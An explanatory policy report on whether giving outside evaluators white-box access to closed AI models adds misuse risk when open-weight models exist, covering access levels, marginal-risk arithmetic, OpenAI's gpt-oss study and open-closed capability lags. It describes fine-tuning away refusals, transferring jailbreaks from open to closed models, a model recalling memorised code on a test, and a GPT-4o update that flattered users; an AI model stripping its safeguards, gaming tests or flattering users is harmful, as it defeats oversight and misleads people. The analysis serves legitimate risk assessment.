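# Does giving outsiders the internals of closed AI models add risk when comparable open-weight models exist?

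## What is white-box access, and what is a marginal risk?

White-box access to an AI model is full access to its inner workings. It lets someone read and change the numbers that make up the model and the numbers it computes while handling a request. Companies that keep their best language models on their own servers rarely give outsiders this access, often citing security. Outside researchers mostly send in text and read the text that comes back. One reply is that giving outsiders white-box access to a closed model adds little danger, because anyone can already download models that are nearly as capable, examine their internals and attack them.

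### One prompt, followed through a model

Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "computation" may split into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a series of layers that transform them by multiplication and addition.

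The fixed multipliers in those layers are the weights (also called "parameters"). Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The intermediate results are the activations, which the model recomputes for every prompt.

At the top of the stack the model produces one raw score, a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

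$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness to allow. If "Paris" has a logit of 5, "a" has 3 and "located" has 1 (ignoring every other token), then "Paris" has a probability of about 87% at $T=1$ and about 98% at $T=0.5$. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

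Gradients require a further calculation after that forward run. Someone picks a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the output is from what they want, for instance $L=-\log p(\text{Paris})$. Working backwards through the layers then gives $\partial L/\partial w$ for each weight $w$, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeats this calculation many times, each time moving every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Attackers want gradients because the same calculation, applied to the input, shows which changes to the prompt would push the model towards a chosen answer. With images, they can follow the gradient pixel by pixel. Text changes only in whole tokens, so attacks on language models need workarounds, such as using the gradient to guide a search over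 edits to the text, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains.

So what can a person do with each of these?

With logits, a tester can read off how likely a rare answer is instead of estimating it from thousands of sampled replies. With activations, a researcher can train a "probe", a small classifier that tries to detect from the internal numbers what the model represents. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. Black-box testers can only compare the model's replies to conservative and liberal users. If a probe could not tell from the activations which kind of user was talking, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to users' politics. Researchers can also overwrite activations while the model runs, for example by setting part of the network to zero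 to see what stops working. Bucknall and Trager point out that viewing activations and changing them are separate permissions. A researcher can zero out a component without seeing its values, and can train a probe on activations that stay hidden.

An outsider with gradients can optimise attacks instead of guessing at them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, also uses gradients, and it can bring out abilities that earlier safety training suppressed.

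The weights differ from the other internals because anyone who has them, and the hardware to run them, can compute all the others with no one monitoring them or able to revoke their access.

### Degrees of access

The terms for these arrangements come from software testing. Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI audits and added "de facto white-box" access, which they describe as a very light shade of grey.

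| Access | What the outsider gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts in, outputs out | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on some other model and tried on this one |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, run through an interface that does not let the user copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
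| White-box | Everything, including the weights | Copying the model |

The bottom two rows differ only in whether the user can copy the parameters. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, every other technique that works with white-box access also works with de facto white-box access. The claim that researchers need white-box methods is therefore different from the claim that they need the weights, though people on both sides of the debate often conflate them. Keeping the weights private while allowing these methods takes some engineering. Casper and colleagues warn that an interface that never releases the weights might still return numbers, such as weights multiplied by activations, from which a user could reconstruct the weights. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless.

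They also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including training data, source code, documentation, and the results of internal tests. Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights but none of this information.

### The model and the system around it

A chatbot is a model inside a larger system. The developer adds standing instructions that precede every conversation, tools the model may call, and classifiers (separate, usually smaller models) that screen inputs and outputs. When a dangerous request fails, the model may lack the ability, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a classifier may have stepped in. An outside tester may not be able to tell which. Casper and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of black-box testing, since the tester cannot examine the filters separately from the rest of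 the system.

Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have not had the training that teaches refusal. These are useful for measuring the worst a model could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used a helpful-only version of its closed model o3 as an upper bound on what an adversary could extract by tricking the ordinary model or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

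Testing a helpful-only model requires no access to internals. Testers type prompts and read the replies, as with any chatbot. This complicates any scale that treats shallow access as safe and deep access as dangerous, including the most detailed one available, from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). That paper starts from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but largely leaves the term undefined. The paper proposes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work.

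Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with little information. The evaluator can query the model before release, sample versions from different stages of training, read its written-out reasoning, use a helpful-only variant and switch the classifiers on or off. The developer shares the standing instructions, an outline of the topics in the training data and some details of the safeguards, and gives the evaluator at least 20 business days.

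AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, control token sampling, and see the output log probabilities and the classifiers' responses. The developer also explains in detail how it ran its own tests.

At AL3, the evaluator gets full access to activations, gradients and logits, can fine-tune the model with their own loss function, and can test the classifiers directly. The developer provides its full internal reports, a breakdown of the training data and the thresholds at which its filters trigger, and gives the evaluator more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

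Charnock and colleagues label AL3 "white-box", but nothing in their list requires the developer to release a copy of the weights. An AL3 evaluator could work with what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The two papers also classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and only the use of a custom loss function as white-box. The levels track how much an evaluator can find out rather than how much harm the evaluator could do. The version of the model most directly useful to a criminal, the one that does not refuse, is already available at AL1.

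### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The press often calls such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or training process.

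Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall an open one. Users can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and share the altered copy. The weights don't include the hosted service's filters, so anyone who runs the model at home decides whether to add a classifier. A determined user can therefore turn an open-weight model into a helpful-only model, whereas the developer of a closed model decides whether to share its helpful-only version.

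### Marginal risk and its baseline

Suppose a librarian is deciding whether to lend out a manual on picking locks, and the bookshop across the road sells the same manual. The marginal risk of lending it is the number of burglaries that would happen with the loan but not without it, rather than all burglaries by people who have read the library's copy. The baseline is the world without the loan, where burglars can still buy the manual from the bookshop, so the marginal risk may be close to zero even if a burglar borrows the library's copy. But suppose the library's copy also has the alarm codes of houses on the street written in its margins. The bookshop doesn't sell those codes, so its copy doesn't reduce the marginal risk of lending them out.

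In symbols, with $H$ for the total harm,

$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{access given}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{access refused}].$$

The result can be negative. If outside researchers find flaws that the developer then repairs, access lowers the total.

The idea of marginal risk entered the AI debate through an argument about publishing weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already make possible, and set out a six-step procedure for answering. They also noted that an analyst may choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, built its 2024 report on open weights around the same comparison and added that a future release counts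 as a marginal risk only to the extent that it adds risk beyond the weights already in circulation. OpenAI's 2025 study is an example of such a comparison. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company compared them with three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with the helpful-only o3.

That debate was about the marginal risk of releasing models openly, with closed models as part of the background. The question here is how much risk access to a closed model's internals adds when open-weight models are already available.

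Releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible and reaches everybody, while an access agreement reaches a few named people and the developer can end it, at least as long as nothing leaks. The baseline for marginal risk includes the closed model's public interface as well as existing open models, since anyone with an account can already probe the product and try to get round its safeguards. Each new open-weight release also raises the harm that would happen anyway, so an estimate of marginal risk from two years ago is a poor guide to today's risk.

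### Three kinds of harm

Charnock and colleagues group several dangers of wider access under the heading of security. These dangers need to be considered separately, because a downloadable model is a good substitute for some of what an attacker might want but can't replace the rest.

One kind of harm is using the model's abilities against third parties. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only version for assistance with a cyberattack. The victim may have no connection to the developer, and the attacker does not care whose model it is, provided it is good enough.

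Attacks on the deployed product and its users are a separate matter because they target a particular model. An evaluator who has fine-tuned that model and tested its classifiers knows where the safeguards fail. If the evaluator's notes leak, others can use them to get forbidden output past the live service's filters or to make a customer's assistant misbehave.

Another risk is that a rival obtains the developer's secrets, such as its architecture, training methods or weights, which would harm the developer first. Secrets can be stolen, but they can also leak by accident. Charnock and colleagues mention evaluators who work for several developers and unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

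Stealing a closed model's weights can cause all three. The thief has the model's most valuable secret, can search for attacks on the live product at leisure, and can train the model to stop refusing requests and then use it for anything it can do.

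## How does the argument from open models run, and is its baseline fair?

A developer who refuses white-box access because someone might misuse the model can expect this reply:

1. Access to a closed model's internals is dangerous only so far as it lets someone do harm that they could not have done without it.
2. Anyone can already download open-weight models, study their internals and train away their refusals.
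3. For the harm in question, either an open model is about as useful as the closed one, or an attack built on an open model already gets the closed one to help.
4. So a misuser who obtained the closed model's internals could do little that they could not do before.
5. Therefore giving outside researchers those internals adds little risk of misuse.

Premise 3 contains two routes to the conclusion. Suppose someone wants help breaking into a hospital's network. In the substitution route, they download an open model, remove its refusals and use it instead of the closed one. In the transfer route, they still want to use the closed model, so they develop their attack on an open one. They can use its gradients and make as many attempts as they like to find a prompt that defeats its safety training. Then they paste that prompt into the closed model's public chat window.

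The argument holds for a given misuse, such as planning the break-in, if either an open model is good enough to do it or borrowed prompts get the closed model to do it. A critic has to show that both routes fail for the same misuse. The defender needs at least one working route for each serious misuse, because an open model that writes phishing emails as well as any closed one may be hopeless at finding unknown flaws in well-protected software.

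The argument applies mainly to misuse against third parties. Someone who wants to subvert a bank's customer-service assistant has to attack the model behind it, so an open model helps them only if attacks developed on it also work on the bank's model. A rival who wants a developer's architecture won't find it in another company's weights.

### Where the premises come from

Nobody seems to have published the full argument, and its parts come mostly from the debate about releasing weights. Premise 1 is the marginal-risk principle of Kapoor and colleagues, which is now widely accepted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be measured against existing alternatives.

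Tse and colleagues apply the substitution route to open releases, arguing that a model that merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. The transfer route appears as a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026): malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, and such flaws are harder to find through the closed model alone because its provider controls and monitors use. This is a reason to worry about releasing open weights, but once they are out, it is also a reason to worry less about giving researchers access to closed models' internals, since attackers already have a way around the monitoring.

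The argument from open releases might not extend to access agreements. Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the riskiest of their three levels because activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the closed model, possibly including its weights. An open model is a poor substitute for those parts. Charnock and colleagues add that de facto white-box access or on-site work can reduce the risk.

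### The argument in numbers

A simple formula separates the quantities that people disagree about. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for white-box access:

$$\Delta R = q \times (s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}) \times H$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the access reaches a misuser, through a dishonest evaluator, a theft or a leak. $s_{\text{with}}$ is that person's chance of succeeding with the closed model's internals, $s_{\text{without}}$ is their best chance without the internals, and $H$ is the size of the harm if they succeed.

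Take $q$ = 1% and a harm of $100 million. Suppose the misuser would succeed 10% of the time without the internals. If the internals raise that to 12%, the added risk is

$$0.01 \times (0.12 - 0.10) \times \$100\text{m} = \$20{,}000.$$

If they raise it to 30%, the added risk is

$$0.01 \times (0.30 - 0.10) \times \$100\text{m} = \$200{,}000.$$

All these numbers are invented. The misuser's chance of success is 2.5 times higher in the second case, but the added risk is ten times higher, because the formula subtracts what they could have done anyway. Tighter security can offset this increase. If $q$ is 0.1% instead of 1%, the larger gap also adds only $20,000.

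The two routes enter through the word "best":

$$s_{\text{without}} = \max(s_{\text{open}},\ s_{\text{transfer}},\ s_{\text{other}})$$

where the last term covers everything else, such as web search or ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) written against the public product. Say the 10% comes from an open model, while transferred attacks on the closed product would succeed 6% of the time and nothing else does better than 3%. A critic then shows that the open model is much worse than everyone thought and deserves only 3%. The baseline falls to 6%, because the misuser switches to transferred attacks. Only by discrediting those as well does the critic get it down to 3%.

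Small differences are also hard to measure. If each success rate is uncertain by two percentage points, the true gap between 12% and 10% could be anywhere from minus two to six points, while the gap between 30% and 10% would still be at least 16 percentage points. A finding that access "adds almost nothing" may therefore mean only that the test was too imprecise to detect what it adds.

The formula also assumes that the misuser would make the attempt anyway and find the best alternative. Some people do harm because a tool is readily available, and for them $s_{\text{without}}$ should be lower than a skilled tester's score with the same open model.

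### Six steps, applied to white-box access

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their procedure for open releases, but each step has a counterpart here.

The first step is to specify the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it. This requires careful description more than new evidence. A dishonest evaluator planning a cyberattack is one threat, and a burglar who steals an honest evaluator's login is another. The attacker's resources set the baseline. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can fully fine-tune a model, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so a lone criminal may not have a near-frontier alternative in practice. But if a professional team strips a model's safeguards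 and republishes it, the lone criminal only needs to download the result.

There is plenty of evidence that people already misuse open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It is less clear how much open models add to rarer and more destructive crimes. The paper lists the counterfactual risk of open models compared with closed ones as an uncertainty, so the baseline in this argument is partly a guess.

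Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe and recommend examining how well its existing defences work. Closed developers can monitor accounts, filter outputs and ban users. Yet in several studies cited by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, researchers elicited harmful behaviour from closed models through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell, so the baseline should include those services. No outside evaluator had piloted a white-box interface by January 2026, so it is unknown how well the defences around one would work.

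The fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, is the least developed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among its example research questions how different forms of access affect the risks of misuse and model theft. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give one team a closed model's internals, give a matched team the best open model and the public product, and compare how often each succeeds at the same tasks.

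Gaps like this were common in the open-weights debate too. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their six steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six of them. In their own two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Such judgments go out of date. The one on software flaws dates from February 2024. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

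New risks are easier to defend against under an access agreement than after an open release, because the developer can still act unless the weights leak. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were already downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote. However, there is little evidence on whether a developer would notice an evaluator misusing white-box tools in time to stop it.

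The last step is to state the argument's assumptions. It assumes that open models stay close to closed ones on dangerous tasks, or that attacks keep transferring. It also assumes that the access goes no further than intended. Kapoor and colleagues add that the procedure can't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

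*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* comes closest to a real test. OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker to learn what a capable one could do with gpt-oss-120b after its release. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, and could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

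The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward, to bring the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while keeping its general abilities. Then they trained separate versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They taught the biology version to use a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which the closed model o3 had inserted errors. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string.

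The standard was the "High" capability level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat.

| Test | Harmfully trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best; about level on some tests |
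| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks to break into | Both at 0% without hints | No comparison |

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Making that many attempts might be workable for someone searching code offline, but it would expose an intruder on a live system. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's model card.

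OpenAI didn't give its three open comparison models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. The researchers also acknowledged that some results were too noisy to show whether two models differed, and that their datasets left things out, such as real-world flaws unknown to the software's makers.

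METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the claim that comparable open models already existed more easily than the claim that gpt-oss was below High.

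OpenAI was studying an open release, but its results can also be used to assess the harmfully trained gpt-oss as an alternative to misusing o3, a closed model. In that comparison, gpt-oss was a fairly good substitute for o3 in biology and a weaker one in cybersecurity. Similarly, after OpenAI trained the refusals out of o4-mini, a smaller closed model, that model scored about the same as gpt-oss on general and biology-related tests.

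This comparison doesn't settle the question, for two reasons. First, o3 understates what closed models could do, since OpenAI was already treating a stronger closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Second, o3 did not get the harmful training that gpt-oss did, and someone able to fine-tune a closed model might get more out of it than they could with prompts. METR mentions an early draft with preliminary results from applying the harmful training to o4-mini, which is the sort of measurement that $s_{\text{with}}$ requires. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores show how one might measure the gap between today's models but are little evidence of its size.

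### The rising baseline

Suppose the best open model gives someone trying to misuse it a 10% chance of success, and a developer releases one that gives 12%. Marginal-risk reasoning accepts the release because the increase is only two percentage points. The baseline is now 12%, so the next developer may release a model that gives 14%. After ten such releases the chance is 30%. The total increase is as large as the gap in the earlier example, though each release added only two points.

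In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". Tse and colleagues make the same point and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. But their own framework doesn't fully avoid the problem. It recommends lighter evaluation for open models well below the closed frontier, so as that frontier rises, more capable open models qualify for lighter evaluation.

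Open and closed developers can each use the other's models to justify their own releases. Kapoor and colleagues allow closed models as a baseline, so an open developer can point out that closed models already offer an ability. A closed developer can then point to the open release. If each treats the other's latest release as part of the baseline, both can keep releasing more capable models.

This counts against white-box access less than it first appears. An open release raises the baseline for everybody, while an agreement with ten evaluators gives attackers elsewhere nothing new unless something leaks. If a developer refuses the agreement, the total risk hardly changes, because the open models remain available. The present-day baseline is therefore the right one for deciding whether to give one evaluator access to one model, however regrettable the process that produced it. Those who release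 the models and the governments that set the rules for releases are responsible for the rise in the baseline.

The objection does defeat any standing permission to share internals. Open models may be nearly as good as this year's closed model but not the next one. Even if they keep up, both may become so dangerous that a 1% chance of a leak is no longer tolerable, because the harm $H$ has grown while the gap stayed the same. A developer who relies on the argument has to make the comparison again for each model and each kind of misuse.

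The comparison must also account for effort. The gpt-oss attackers had OpenAI's own training tools and a budget that could run to millions of dollars, but a misuser who obtains a helpful-only closed model needs neither. For an attacker with little money, the fair baseline is an open model that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards and published, which may be well below what OpenAI achieved. For a government, the baseline may be higher than OpenAI's result.

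A baseline with a fixed date avoids some of the drift. The *Preparedness Framework* uses one for biology, where a model's help counts towards the High threshold if it is meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Ten successive increases of two points then count as twenty, no matter who made them. But a fixed baseline doesn't isolate what one more decision adds, because it counts against a new model all the help that older models already give. A developer needs the 2021 comparison to judge how dangerous the model is, and a comparison with today's tools to judge what a particular evaluator's access would change.

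### Relative clauses in company and EU rules

But the same framework has a clause headed "Marginal risk" that lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when the framework came out.

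If the other developer publishes the weights of a model with High capability in biology, its safeguards give almost no protection, and nearly any protection OpenAI keeps would be "more protective". Only the condition about overall risk would then limit how far OpenAI could reduce its safeguards, and the clause doesn't say what baseline an increase in risk is measured against. If OpenAI compared each change with the situation just before it, a series of small reductions could pass, just as a series of small releases can. Public acknowledgement of each reduction would at least let outsiders count them.

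The clause doesn't mention outside evaluators, but a better argument for giving them access appears elsewhere in the framework. It lists "trust-based access" among the possible safeguards against malicious users, meaning that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. A vetted evaluator fits that description regardless of what rivals have released.

These provisions may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. However, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 update when it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes reviews at each stage of development that apply an absolute test of whether the combined protections are sufficient for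 a model's capabilities and access.

Anthropic's rules have also come to depend on its competitors. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, whether or not that competitor had released anything dangerous.

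The EU's Code of Practice uses comparisons between models to set how much checking a new one needs. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if the new model brings no materially different dangers and does no better on relevant capability tests. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a developer can't justify its model by comparing it with a rival's reckless release. This makes the Code's baseline less likely to rise than the one in OpenAI's clause. But a model that qualifies is exempt from the Code's requirement of independent external evaluation for that risk, so a favourable comparison gives the developer a reason to give fewer outsiders access.

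## How far do open models trail closed ones, and does the gap matter?

An attacker who makes do with an open model loses whatever the closed one does better. People usually express that loss as a lag, saying that open models are so many months behind. To compute it, take an open model released on date $D$ with a score of $S$ on some test, and find the earliest date $T$ by which any closed model had scored at least $S$. Then

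$$\text{lag} = D - T.$$

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of general ability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025, with 150.0. The first closed model to match or exceed it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 followed 153 days later, a lag of five months.

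Small errors in the score can change that answer a lot. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score were 149, it would only have matched GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. If it were 155, its nearest match would have been Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and the lag would be about two and a half months. The other models' scores are uncertain too, but some errors probably affect all of them alike, so the lag is less uncertain than these examples suggest. Still, the average lag of several open models is more reliable than the lag of one.

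A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same formula on another index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model on that index, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag is also measured on the day the open model is released, so attackers who depend on open weights fall further behind until someone publishes a better open model.

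### Estimates since late 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points on its index. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures describe general ability, and most of the evidence on dangerous tasks comes from cybersecurity.

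In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap between open and closed models' cyber capabilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months.

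The testers also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on these ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the strongest closed models at cyberattacks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

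The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a method from exam statistics. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), every model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, every task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

The evaluators fitted these numbers to a large set of test results and compared the abilities of old and new models. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored similarly to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks.

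Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals to measure 291 cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert. It found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent estimate, from October 2026, comes from Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

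| Estimate | Open models | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Open models as a group | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General / cyber | About 6 / about 4 months |
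| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The estimates of the lag use different methods, but all fall between three and seven months. It is much less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but the cyber estimates come from different tests, and Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew by a month.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards when testing ability. Testing without safeguards is the right comparison for white-box access, since the worry is someone who has got past them.

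This evidence does not settle the question for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biological questions than American models do, but it scored the answers for compliance and detail, not correctness. The gpt-oss study is still the main evidence comparing how useful open and closed models are for biological misuse, and its models date from 2025.

### Why an average can mislead

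On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving any given task. A closed model with that lead over an open one would succeed 99.5% of the time on an easy task that the open model solves 95% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice. On a hard task that the open model solves 1% of the time, the closed model would succeed about 9% of the time.

Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

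| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |

Anyone who averaged over tests like the science and maths ones would conclude that open models had caught up.

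PortBench is also private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI wrote itself. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people behind the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and an open model can perform worse there than it should.

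A model can also score well on a test by recalling code from memory. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether memorization makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

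The bigger problem with averages is that a half-finished break-in may do little harm. If an attack has 32 steps and every step must work, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the attack in 52% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 90% it completes 3%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often retry one, but the arithmetic shows how a small lead on individual skills can become a large lead in finished attacks.

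### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) repeats this result. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 on average.

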